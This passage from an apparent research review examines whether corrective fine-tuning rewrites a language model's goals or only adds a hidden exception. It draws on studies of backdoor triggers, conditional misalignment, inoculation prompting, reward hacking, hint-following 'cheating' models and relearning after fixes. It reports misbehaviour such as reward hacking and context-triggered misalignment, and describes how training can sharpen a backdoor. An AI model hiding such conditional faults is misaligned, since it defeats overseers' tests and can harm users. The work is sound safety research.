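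At the start of the network, the trigger's own tokens held the signal. Between layers 3 and 7 of 32, many attention heads copied it to the last position in the prompt, where it stayed until the final layer turned it into French output. Researchers who tested only the middle layers would find that the change depended on the last position and could mistake it for a change common to all inputs. In these experiments the trigger came at the end of the prompt, so the last position was also part of the trigger. A condition that appears earlier in the prompt might leave a clearer trace at its own tokens.

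The detector also responded to more than the exact phrase used in training. The Latin words worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders, and about 70% of the time in reverse. Researchers looking for an exception's condition should therefore expect it to cover more than the exact wording in the training data.

An exception can also act through components that ordinary behaviour uses, so finding a fix in shared components does not rule out an exception. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the 10 heads that mattered most for the trigger with the 10 that mattered most for producing French or German in ordinary text. The two lists scored between 0.18 and 0.43 on the overlap measure that Pandere and colleagues used, across three sizes of Gaperon, compared with less than 0.01 for random lists.

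The condition may also be a matter of degree. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on harmful advice with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious. This method, inoculation prompting, is meant to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to conversations without that prompt. They then tried many other system prompts and compared the activations at the last prompt token with the average at that position in the training examples.

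The more similar the activations were, the more often the bad behaviour returned. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.77 for the 14-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the prompts' texts. If the same held in the worked example, c would take values between 0 and 1, and a search for particular words could miss inputs that partly switch the exception on. But these are correlations, and Kwon and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changes the behaviour.

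### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, suggest that fine-tuned models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only when the prompt contains certain cues. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose an explanation of when a learned behaviour stays in one context and when it spreads. In their account, a chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents without special instructions, which influences its behaviour in every context. A system prompt can add a local persona, such as a noir detective. Training in a context close to the default should change the default persona, so the learned behaviour should spread widely, while training in a distant context should change only the local persona. This idea is related to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, but its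 prediction about context is more specific.

To measure the spread, Zhao and colleagues train a model with one system prompt and test it with that prompt and others. Let B be the rate of the learned behaviour. The narrowness is

Δ = B(training prompt) − average B(other prompts)

The average leaves out prompts that explicitly request the behaviour. In one case, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins, using the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The model mentioned them in 56.0% of its replies with that prompt and 39.4% with other prompts, so Δ was 16.6 percentage points. A low Δ can show that a behaviour has spread, but only if the model learned it well, because a model that learned nothing would also have a Δ of zero.

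The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong answers, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They used 15 system prompts for each behaviour and model, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they ran each system prompt with 10,000 web texts and averaged the activations at the last input token. They measured the distance between this average and the average without a system prompt.

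Contexts farther from the default tended to produce narrower learning. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues treat distance as a guide to which contexts will give narrower results, not as a way to calculate how far a behaviour will spread. A few of the 15 prompts also request one of the trained behaviours, such as short reasoning. These prompts leave training less to change, which could make the result narrower for reasons unrelated to distance.

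Similar activations don't guarantee similar behaviour either. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) transferred the K/V cache between two personas in the same model (*K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*). Replacing the whole cache matched the target persona's activations more closely than replacing only layers 9 to 20, but made the text more repetitive.

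To find out which tokens carried the learned behaviour, Zhao and colleagues took models fine-tuned on goblins and on reward hacking and replaced their activations with the original model's, one layer at a time. They replaced activations either at the system prompt and the markers around it or at the assistant header. Narrow behaviours depended more on the system prompt, and broad ones more on the header. In a model trained to reward hack with the helpful-assistant prompt, replacing the header's activations at layer 16 lowered the reward-hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

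This fits the prediction that a conditional change depends on the tokens that signal its condition. However, each training set used a single system prompt, so the system prompt and the header were identical in every example. This repetition may explain why the user's words mattered less in the cache experiments, but it alone cannot explain why some models relied on the system prompt and others on the header.

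Breadth also depends on which layers researchers train. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe medical advice and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on other topics. After a standard transformation of the rates, the points for different models and training settings fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other topic) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic)

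Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and the slope β measures how strongly the behaviour carries over. For do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The slope was lower for the last layers in all 10 topic pairs. But for sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. A narrow result may therefore come from which layers were trained, even when the model has not learned to detect a particular context.

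### Moving a context towards the default persona

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether changing the distance affects how widely a behaviour spreads. They first trained Qwen3-4B on a behaviour without a system prompt, then trained it on the same or another behaviour with a persona prompt. In every combination, the first stage made the behaviour trained in the second stage spread more widely. When both stages trained the goblins behaviour, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points.

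Part of that fall is unsurprising, because the first stage alone raised goblin mentions under other prompts to 46.4%. The second stage raised them further, to 68.0%. Without the first stage, the rate was 0.4%. The result for different behaviours is more informative, because the first stage did not directly teach the second behaviour. After goblin training, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

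In a more direct test, the researchers trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a persona prompt as it would without one. They then taught it a new behaviour with the same persona prompt. For a "playful mentor" prompt, the distance from the default fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014, and later learning became broader:

| First stage | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: reward hacking |
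|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Match playful mentor to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Match playful mentor to amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Match playful mentor to competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Match two unrelated personas | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the default had the largest effect on all three behaviours, but distance from the default does not explain all the results. Goblin mentions spread more after matching the competitor persona than after matching the amnesiac, even though matching the competitor left the mentor further from the default. Training on unrelated personas barely changed the distance but still made sycophancy less narrow.

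The intervention's effect also has a simpler explanation. Training a model to answer the same way with and without a prompt teaches it to ignore the prompt. A model that ignores the prompt cannot confine a new behaviour to it, whether or not a shared persona exists.

The researchers also made learning narrower with persona-preserving regularisation, which penalises the model when its responses without a system prompt differ from the original model's. In the goblin example, this method cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%.

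The penalty also helped create backdoors. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with a fixed session number in the system prompt. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time with that number and 48.8% with other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%. The same training examples can therefore produce a broad change or a conditional one, depending on whether training discourages the broad one. The training data for ordinary fixes often includes no examples from outside the targeted situation, so it may not determine whether the change is broad or conditional.

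### How personas relate to rewriting and exceptions

A narrow change in Zhao and colleagues' experiments resembles an exception. It appears under one system prompt, depends on that prompt's tokens and leaves behaviour elsewhere largely unchanged. But a persona that appears under only one prompt might have its own goals. If training changed the playful mentor persona's goals, it would have rewritten one of the model's several goals without adding an override. Replacing the activations at the system prompt could remove the behaviour whether training rewrote a goal or added an exception.

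A changed shared persona matches a rewritten goal less closely. Mentioning goblins in every conversation is a habit that need not involve any change in how the model ranks outcomes. Reweighting would also affect behavior across contexts, as would an exception whose condition nearly always holds. All of these could act through the assistant header.

The experiments also add behaviours, whereas a fix has to stop an existing one. The original model in these studies had no strong tendency to mention goblins or answer in German, so there was no old goal for an override to suppress. To test a fix, researchers would have to make these swaps between the cheating model and its fixed version. They would also have to leave out the reasoning the model writes before answering, because it may already contain the decision to choose E.

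The narrowness measure would also need adapting, because it compares system prompts, and a fix may depend on another part of the input. Suppose a fix lowers cheating by 60 percentage points when the hint comes before the answer options and by 10 points when it comes after them, whatever the system prompt. Its narrowness is zero across system prompts, which suggests a change to the shared persona, but 60 − 10 = 50 points across hint positions, as one might expect from an exception for early hints. The comparison therefore has to include contexts where the suspected condition doesn't hold.

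## Brief retraining and what it brings back

In reactivation training, researchers train the fixed model on examples of the old behaviour and count how many it takes for the behaviour to return. Unlike swapping activations between models, this does not require any idea of where in the network to look. A quick return supposedly means that the fix never removed the behaviour, since rebuilding the old mechanism should take more training than weakening whatever suppresses it.

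The weak point in this argument is that a model may quickly learn a behaviour it never had. Copying the letter from a hint, for example, isn't hard to learn. The number of retraining examples therefore means little without a second count to compare it with.

### Measuring savings

Ebbinghaus, a pioneer of memory research, found that people relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it, and psychologists call the difference savings. For a fix, one can define it as

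savings at rate r = 1 − N_fixed(r) / N_never(r)

N_fixed(r) is the number of examples the fixed model needs before it shows the behaviour at rate r. N_never(r) is the same count for a model that never had the behaviour and gets the same training. Suppose the fixed model cheats half the time after 100 examples. If the other model needs 1,000, savings are 90%. If it needs 110, savings are only 9%, and the fixed model's quick return mostly shows that cheating is easy to learn. Savings are negative if the fixed model needs more examples than the other model.

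Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, made this comparison with speech recognition models. They trained each model on one language and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted into families that speak a different language. A model that moved from German to French soon did about as badly on German as on scrambled audio. But models with early exposure relearned their lost language 14% faster than models without it. They also did better than models whose first language was related to the lost one, so the advantage didn't come only from general familiarity with similar sounds. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never heard the language. It therefore came from low-level features of sound, which fits the earlier evidence that relearning depends on surviving features.

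The choice of comparison model matters a great deal. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without ever rewarding them for predicting the right reply to a check, but the models still learned much of the skill from the rest of the game. One of them ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a model with full training and 30% by chance. Its main fault was giving about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check.

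When the researchers trained such models on replies to check, the models reached the target level with 0.10% to 0.78% of the data that an untrained network needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting a short warm-up that contained no replies to check. Comparing them with an untrained network would therefore show savings of more than 90% for a skill that nobody had taught them. The right comparison is a model with the same general training that lacks only the behaviour in question. Models also needed less data to learn as they improved, so the fast return of a behaviour is probably weaker evidence in more capable models.

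The two models may also start from different levels. A fix rarely brings a behaviour down to zero, and a model that starts at 6% may reach 30% sooner than one that starts at 1%. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts each starting level, then estimates what the savings would be for facts on which the model showed no leftover advantage before relearning. The estimated savings stayed positive. In the cheating case, the untouched model starts higher than the fixed one. It had not yet been taught to cheat, but it already followed hints 26.1% of the time, far more often than the fixed model.

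### Wrappers over old abilities

Much of the current interest in reactivation goes back to *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposed that fine-tuning usually leaves an old ability in place and adds a small transformation on top, called a wrapper. If the old ability computes f(x), the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper.

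The experiments testing this used tasks simple enough to know what the network should compute. Some models came from Tracr, which converts a short program directly into a transformer's weights. Others learned to count letters in strings generated from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a model that had learned to count the letter a was then trained to count the letter b. In some training sets, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's as before and adding one, which would make the wrapper g(n) = n + 1.

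Models that had seldom counted b's before fine-tuning seemed to take this shortcut. They did well on strings with the extra b and badly on strings without it. When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at its new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from activations, could also still recover the number of a's. In the Tracr models, attention stayed on the letter a.

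Jain and colleagues then trained the models to count a's again. Models that had often counted b's in their original training did well within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had rarely counted b's, which had the clearest wrappers, took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b's first needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and learned only at the higher learning rate. The models with the clearest wrappers therefore needed only about a third fewer steps than the comparison model. This suggests that fast recovery isn't a reliable sign of a wrapper, since these models recovered more slowly than those with less clear wrappers.

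In a more realistic test, the researchers trained small models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then trained the twists away. The control had never seen a story with a twist. The table shows how often the models wrote one as training on twists resumed, for fixes that used the higher learning rate:

| Model | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
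| Twist stories filtered out of the fine-tuning data | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering plus randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering plus "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second row is the most informative because that model and the control both started at 12%, while the other two models started ahead. The second-row model was ahead of the control after 30 and 300 steps, but the control had caught up by 3,000. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on as few as 16 stories.

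A wrapper, like an exception, leaves the old mechanism running. But these experiments did not look for a condition that switches the wrapper on, and they tested an ability, counting letters, rather than a goal. They are good evidence that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it, but weaker evidence about how corrective training affects a preference.

### The path between two sets of weights

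A related test looks at the weights that lie between two models. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other:

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ_1 + t·θ_2

Lubana and colleagues measure the loss at each point along a path from one model's weights to another's. There is a barrier if the loss anywhere on the path rises above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Two models count as mechanistically similar if changes to the same aspects of the input leave their performance unharmed. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that when a barrier separates two models that both do well on the same data, the models must work by different mechanisms. The comparison has to account for reorderings of a network's internal units, which change its weights but not its behaviour.

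To test the conjecture, the researchers trained image classifiers on pictures with a small box whose position indicated the correct label, then fine-tuned them on pictures without the box. At small and medium learning rates, there was usually no barrier between the old and new weights, and the classifier kept using the box. In one case, it labelled 76% of pictures correctly when there was no box, but 18% when the box was in a random position. When the researchers swapped the picture and kept the box, it gave the label that matched the box 90% of the time. At large learning rates, there was a barrier, and the classifier ignored the box.

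The researchers also built a training method that pushes the weights across a barrier and penalises differences in how the classifier represents pictures with and without the box. The resulting classifier scored 72% to 74% whether the box was absent, present or in a random position.

The results show that fine-tuning on clean data can leave an unwanted mechanism in place. The fix for the cheating model was more direct, since every question contained a hint that contradicted the correct answer. The path test also can't distinguish an exception from a rewrite. Both change how the model responds to hints, so a barrier would be consistent with either. The absence of a barrier wouldn't distinguish them either, because the conjecture does not say that connected models must share a mechanism. In the worked example, the score changes steadily along a straight line from the original model to any of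 the three fixed ones, with no barrier.

### Retraining the cheating model

He and colleagues ran the most relevant reactivation experiments. Besides the cheating model, whose fault has a narrow trigger, they built a model whose fault has a broad trigger by training GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave harmful answers to 29.5% of ordinary open-ended prompts. Because no particular cue sets off this behaviour, they had to use general examples for the fix, 500 in all, of safe, helpful advice.

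The researchers compared several fixes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good answers. Gradient ascent raises the loss on examples of the bad behaviour. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each prompt and strengthens those that score above the group's average. The researchers' own method, PEARL, is a version of GRPO that also makes the model continue from the openings of misbehaving answers and rewards it for recovering. This is meant to keep the fix from affecting only the first few words of a reply. Prefix-SFT uses similar openings but trains on fixed corrections.

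For targeted reactivation, the researchers trained each fixed model on the data that had created the fault. The table gives the percentage of misbehaviour after different numbers of examples:

| Fix | Hints: 0 | Hints: 500 | Hints: 2,000 | Insecure code: 0 | Insecure code: 2,000 | Insecure code: 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 3.83 | 7.21 | 14.82 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 | 1.56 | 5.12 | 12.54 |
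| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 3.15 | 4.30 | 6.28 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.67 |
| Untouched model | 26.1 | – | – | 1.45 | 13.31 | 26.52 |

PEARL was the most durable fix in both settings on GPT-OSS-20B, but on the smaller Qwen3-4B, the supervised fix held up better than PEARL against retraining on 2,000 examples of cheating. For insecure code, the GRPO and PEARL models had a round of supervised training first.

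The researchers also tried benign reactivation, which meant retraining the fixed models on 6,000 mathematics and coding problems unrelated to either fault. Cheating rose from 5.9% to 11.1% after the supervised fix and from 2.0% to 4.1% after PEARL. The problems contained no examples of cheating, so they can't have taught it directly. Training on them may have weakened the fix or moved the model back towards the untouched model's cheating rate of 26.1%. It did not bring back the broad misbehaviour, which fell from 3.62% to 0.88% in the model with the supervised fix.

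He and colleagues call the supervised fix for the broad organism fragile, because misbehaviour climbed back to 14.82%. The last row of the table suggests a different reading. Their appendix labels it "Base", and since it starts at 1.45% it appears to be the model from before any insecure-code training. That makes it the comparison that the savings measure needs. This model passed 13% after only 2,000 examples and reached 19.11% after 6,000. Interpolating between those points, it needed about 3,000 examples to reach 14.82%, while the fixed model needed 18,000. Savings are therefore

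1 − 18,000 / 3,000 = −500%

Retraining did bring the misbehaviour back, but the fixed model picked it up about six times more slowly than a model that had never had it, so the rebound gives no sign that the old fault had remained in the model. One weaker fix trained the model to recognise its own writing. That model's rate of misbehaviour rose from 5.23% to 25.68%, and from 2,000 examples onwards it was about the same as the untouched model's.

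Negative savings don't prove that the fault was gone either. The 500 examples of safe advice may have made the model resistant to this kind of training even if the fault was still there. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the same examples to a model that never had the fault and then train it on insecure code. If the fixed model still relearned faster than that one, the difference would come from having had the fault before.

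No such row exists for the cheating model. The organism's original training, which taught it to cheat, is not a comparable baseline. That training went through 2,000 examples three times and ended at 70.3%, but this single end point doesn't show how many examples were needed to reach 35.5%. The training also updated the weights after every 32 examples, or about 190 times in all, while reactivation updated them after every 128, or about 16 times in the first 2,000 examples.

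The untouched model's starting level is also a problem. After 2,000 examples of cheating, the PEARL model followed hints 21.8% of the time, less than the untouched model did with no such training. The supervised model reached 35.5%, only nine points above the untouched model's starting level. The untouched model might reach 35.5% well before 2,000 examples, and if it did, savings would be negative here too. Giving it the same reactivation training would test this.

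### An edit with a known location

The reactivation experiments so far don't show how a behaviour returns, because nobody knows exactly what the fix changed. Glass and colleagues avoided this problem by making the changes themselves. They used the edit against refusals described earlier and a second edit that shortened the models' replies. After further training, they measured separately how much of each edit remained and how much of its effect on behaviour remained.

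For behaviour they define preservation as

P = (B_base − B_after) / (B_base − B_edited)

where B is the rate of refusal or the average length of a reply. P is 1 if the edit's effect is fully intact and 0 if the behaviour is back where it started. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals fell from 96% to 1% after the edit and rose to 51% after supervised fine-tuning, so P = (96 − 51) / (96 − 1) = 0.47.

For the weights they define a recovery ratio:

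ρ = (‖dᵀW_after‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_base‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

Here d is the edited direction and ‖dᵀW‖ measures how strongly a weight matrix W can write along it. ρ is 0 if the edit is intact and 1 if retraining fully restores that strength.

The average ρ over all 20 runs was 0.004 (the 0.4% mentioned earlier), but the behaviour barely changed in many of those runs. In the five runs where refusals returned most, the edit had lost 69% of its effect on behaviour, and ρ was still only about 0.01. Roughly one in a thousand of the 262,000 or so training examples was a refusal, so about 260 refusals were apparently enough to restore most of the behaviour without undoing the edit. Shorter replies lasted better on average, probably because few training examples countered them.

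The new route isn't clear. Training changed the weights along the edited direction nearly three times as much as along a random one, but the change was almost at right angles to the original pattern. The model may therefore have started to write along the old direction in response to different inputs, or it may have bypassed that direction. Glass and colleagues did not trace the route or check whether removing the direction a second time would stop the recovered refusals, and they measured only the matrices they had edited.

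When retraining brings a behaviour back by a new route, the number of examples needed reflects how easily the model can work around the fix, which depends on what else it has learned. These chat models could already refuse requests in general, and a model whose goal had been rewritten might have learned just as much that it could use to restore the old behaviour.

### Bringing back a behaviour by pruning

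Pruning avoids part of this difficulty because it removes components without further training. If a behaviour appears after pruning, the rest of the network must already have been able to produce it.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) used pruning on models whose training in long reasoning seemed to have made them less safe. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful replies to 33% and 45% of the prompts in JailbreakBench, a standard safety test. Simple reminders and examples in the prompt lowered these rates, which suggested the models could still respond safely.

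The researchers then looked for weights that mattered for reasoning but not for safety. They scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its input, then selected those in the top 40% on reasoning problems, except any in the top 30% on a safety dataset. Removing the selected weights made both models clearly safer, while removing a random 20% did not. Li and colleagues conclude that the weights used for reasoning had been masking a safety mechanism that was still there.

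The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is biased towards it because the selective pruning deliberately spared the parts that mattered most for safety, while the random pruning did not. A better control would spare the same parts and remove others at random. The researchers chose the cut-offs by how safe the pruned models were on JailbreakBench, so that choice accounts for part of the improvement on that test. They also note that the distilled models did not start from safety-trained ones. The pruned models may therefore have shown a general tendency to decline harmful requests, rather than a mechanism that earlier safety training installed and reasoning training hid.

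Li and colleagues also trained small LoRA corrections to bring the full models' activations on harmful prompts closer to those of the pruned models. After 300 steps, harmful replies on JailbreakBench fell to 0% and 1%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped by only one point. The wanted behaviour returned very quickly, but without comparing against a model that never had the mechanism, we can't tell how much of that speed came from a dormant mechanism.

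### Fast return, slow return and no return

High savings are good evidence that something useful for the behaviour survived the fix. It might be the old goal behind an exception, the old mechanism at reduced strength, or only features that a model with a rewritten goal can use to rebuild the old one. Which untrained behaviours return may be more informative than how quickly the trained one does. Marosi and Antal trained a chess model on replies to checks by knights, which a player can't block. It became much better at these, but slightly worse in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. Evidently, learning doesn't always spread far beyond the training examples. If retraining on a few examples of cheating with expert claims also brought back cheating with grading code and metadata, that would suggest that a shared mechanism had returned, though the mechanism could be a shared feature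 and not an intact goal.

Comparing two fixes on the same model can also help, because both start from the same knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) made this comparison with models trained to withhold particular facts. Models trained to refuse or to say they didn't know recovered the facts almost fully within a few steps of relearning, while models treated with unlearning methods recovered less. Training a model to refuse or say it didn't know therefore probably hid more of the knowledge than it removed.

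Slow return of the old behavior is hard to interpret, because a damaged model also relearns slowly. Gradient ascent appears to have damaged the cheating version of Qwen3-4B when He and colleagues applied it. The model then followed hints only 0.6% of the time, but it also answered only 0.7% of hinted questions correctly. Researchers should therefore check that the fixed model still learns other things at a normal speed.

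If the behaviour hardly returns, as after PEARL, the fix is useful whatever its structure. After training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the PEARL model misbehaved 1.67% of the time, compared with 26.52% for a model that had never had the fault. Removing the old goal alone would have left the PEARL model about as easy to corrupt as that other model, so the fix must have added some resistance. That resistance could be a new goal that opposes the misbehaviour, or an override broad enough to cover every prompt in the test. Such an override could survive retraining and still fail on an input that doesn't meet its condition.

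## Behaviour on inputs unlike those used in the fix

An exception produces the same behaviour as a rewritten goal wherever the exception's condition holds. To tell the two apart by behaviour alone, researchers have to find inputs where the condition fails. Inputs like the training examples are unlikely to work, because an exception that stopped the behaviour in training must have applied to nearly all of those examples.

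A new input is useful only if the original model misbehaves on it too. Researchers should therefore run both models and calculate the share of the behaviour that the fix removed:

R = 1 − (rate in the fixed model / rate in the original model)

Suppose the original model cheats on 70% of questions like those used in the fix, but on only 20% of questions with the hint in a footnote. If the fixed model's rates are 7% and 18%, R is 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the footnote questions. The fix has hardly reduced cheating on the footnote questions, though 18% may look tolerable next to the original 70%. If the rates are instead 7% and 2%, R is 0.9 for both groups, and nothing suggests that training added a condition.

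### Four informative changes

| Change to the input | Example for the cheating model | Result that would suggest an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspected condition | Favour E without mentioning an expert, for instance by noting that most earlier users chose it | The model cheats again |
| Move it | Put the same endorsement after the answer options, or in a file the model opens | The model cheats again, although the wording is the same |
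| Reverse its meaning | Keep most of the words, but have the expert reject E | The fixed model treats both versions alike |
| Change the task but keep the goal relevant | Ask for a choice between two suppliers, the worse of which has an expert's endorsement | The model prefers the endorsed supplier |

Removing or moving the condition can also change how strong the hint is, so a reweighted model might cheat on these inputs too. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing hints that the original model followed equally often.

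Testing the fixed model on prompts where the expert rejects E instead of endorsing it helps to identify what triggers the fix. If the model ignores the rejection as readily as the endorsement, the trigger is probably the mention of an expert, whatever the expert claims. This result alone is weak evidence for an exception, because a model that ranks options purely by its own reasoning would also ignore the expert in both cases.

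Testing the model on a different task is the most direct way to check whether its goal changed, but only if the original model pursued the same goal in that task. For example, a model that cheated on multiple-choice questions before the fix may never have favoured endorsed suppliers, in which case not favouring them afterwards wouldn't show that its goal had changed.

A rewritten goal can generalise weakly, so a failure on a new input doesn't always mean the old goal has returned. If the new questions are hard, the model's own reasoning might wrongly favour E. In the worked example, v_new would rise from −1 to perhaps 0.5, and the rewritten model would answer E without any influence from the hint. Such mistakes should be spread across all the wrong options and be about as common without a hint. Mistakes caused by the old goal should cluster on the option the hint names and become more common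 as the hint gets stronger.

A model might also use a new goal in some contexts and its old one in others. Its behaviour would match the exception formula exactly, so researchers would have to examine its internals to tell whether, where it used the new goal, an override was suppressing the old goal or the old goal played no part.

A pass is also ambiguous, because the condition that triggers the fix may have been present in every test. Tests with new experts, subjects and phrasing still contain a multiple-choice question, a hint and the usual template markers. If the fix depends on any of those, the model will pass every test.

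### Faults that depend on context

*Conditional misalignment* shows how a standard test can miss a behaviour that depends on context. In one experiment, the researchers wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes, then asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea.

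The models gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But after training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. The rates rose with the share of poisonous recipes. Nobody had trained the model to treat the sea as a trigger, and these questions were unlike the recipes, so the condition that triggered misaligned answers was broader than the training examples.

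The fish experiment shows that ordinary training can accidentally make a model's behaviour depend on a condition. But that condition triggers a fault rather than a correction, as an exception would. The safe recipes were also in the data from the start, so they did not have to override an existing goal.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, average misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. They then added a system prompt that asked for each answer as a Python string:

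| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

In GPT-4o, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% made little difference to average misalignment. The ordinary conversations seem to have affected where misalignment appeared more than how strong it was. Results on single questions were less predictable, and on some, misalignment peaked at an intermediate mixture, so a test with only one or two questions could mislead.

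In a third experiment, which is closer to a fix, the researchers trained the models first on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt and about a tenth as often without it. The rate for GPT-4o without any of this training was 0%.

The tenfold difference is weaker evidence for an exception than it seems. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is about 10 answers out of 2,400. The coding context also mattered before the fix. In the original research on emergent misalignment, which the paper cites, prompts that resembled coding raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%. Against those figures, the helpful conversations removed more than 99% of the misalignment in both contexts. The comparison is rough because the prompts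 and training runs differ, but an exception limited to ordinary chat should have left much more misalignment in the coding context. Reweighting explains the result at least as well as an exception does.

Rates this low are also easy to miss. If a model misbehaves 0.41% of the time, a test of 100 answers will show no misbehaviour about two-thirds of the time.

*Conditional misalignment* cites a clearer case from Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. R was therefore close to 1 in chat and as low as 0.3 in agent tasks. Either an exception for chat or a new goal that had not generalised to agent tasks would produce this gap.

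### Inoculation prompting

Developers use inoculation prompting to tie a bad behaviour to an instruction they include only in training. The experiments in *Conditional misalignment* suggest that other prompts can also trigger the behaviour.

The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting models gave misaligned answers with that prompt and also with harmless ones, such as a prompt describing the model as truth-seeking. The harmless prompts alone cannot explain this, because they did not produce misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a model trained on secure code.

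Another experiment included prompts with the opposite meaning. The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Hitler's life. All 90 asked for the answer in an unusual format. Without inoculation, models trained on this data gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used that format. The researchers then trained 10 models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They excluded one model because inoculation failed in it. Of the other nine, four never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, and three did so at most 1% of the time.

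When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. It was also substantial with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which gives the opposite instruction, so shared wording evidently mattered more than meaning. Without the format, the models behaved normally whatever the system prompt. A tester who varied only the prompt or only the format could have missed the behaviour.

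The range of prompts that triggered the behaviour varied widely. When asked to be funny in roleplay, some of the models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of answers. With a different inoculation prompt, the behaviour came back only when the test prompt was very similar to it. One training run is therefore a poor guide to which inputs will trigger a behaviour.

The effect was smaller when the training data was on-policy, meaning that the model had written it. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, using either its own answers or Qwen3-32B's. With the inoculation prompt, it was misaligned 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers with a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning. This makes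 sense if the prompt alone already made GPT-4.1 give wrong answers, because training then had less to change. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

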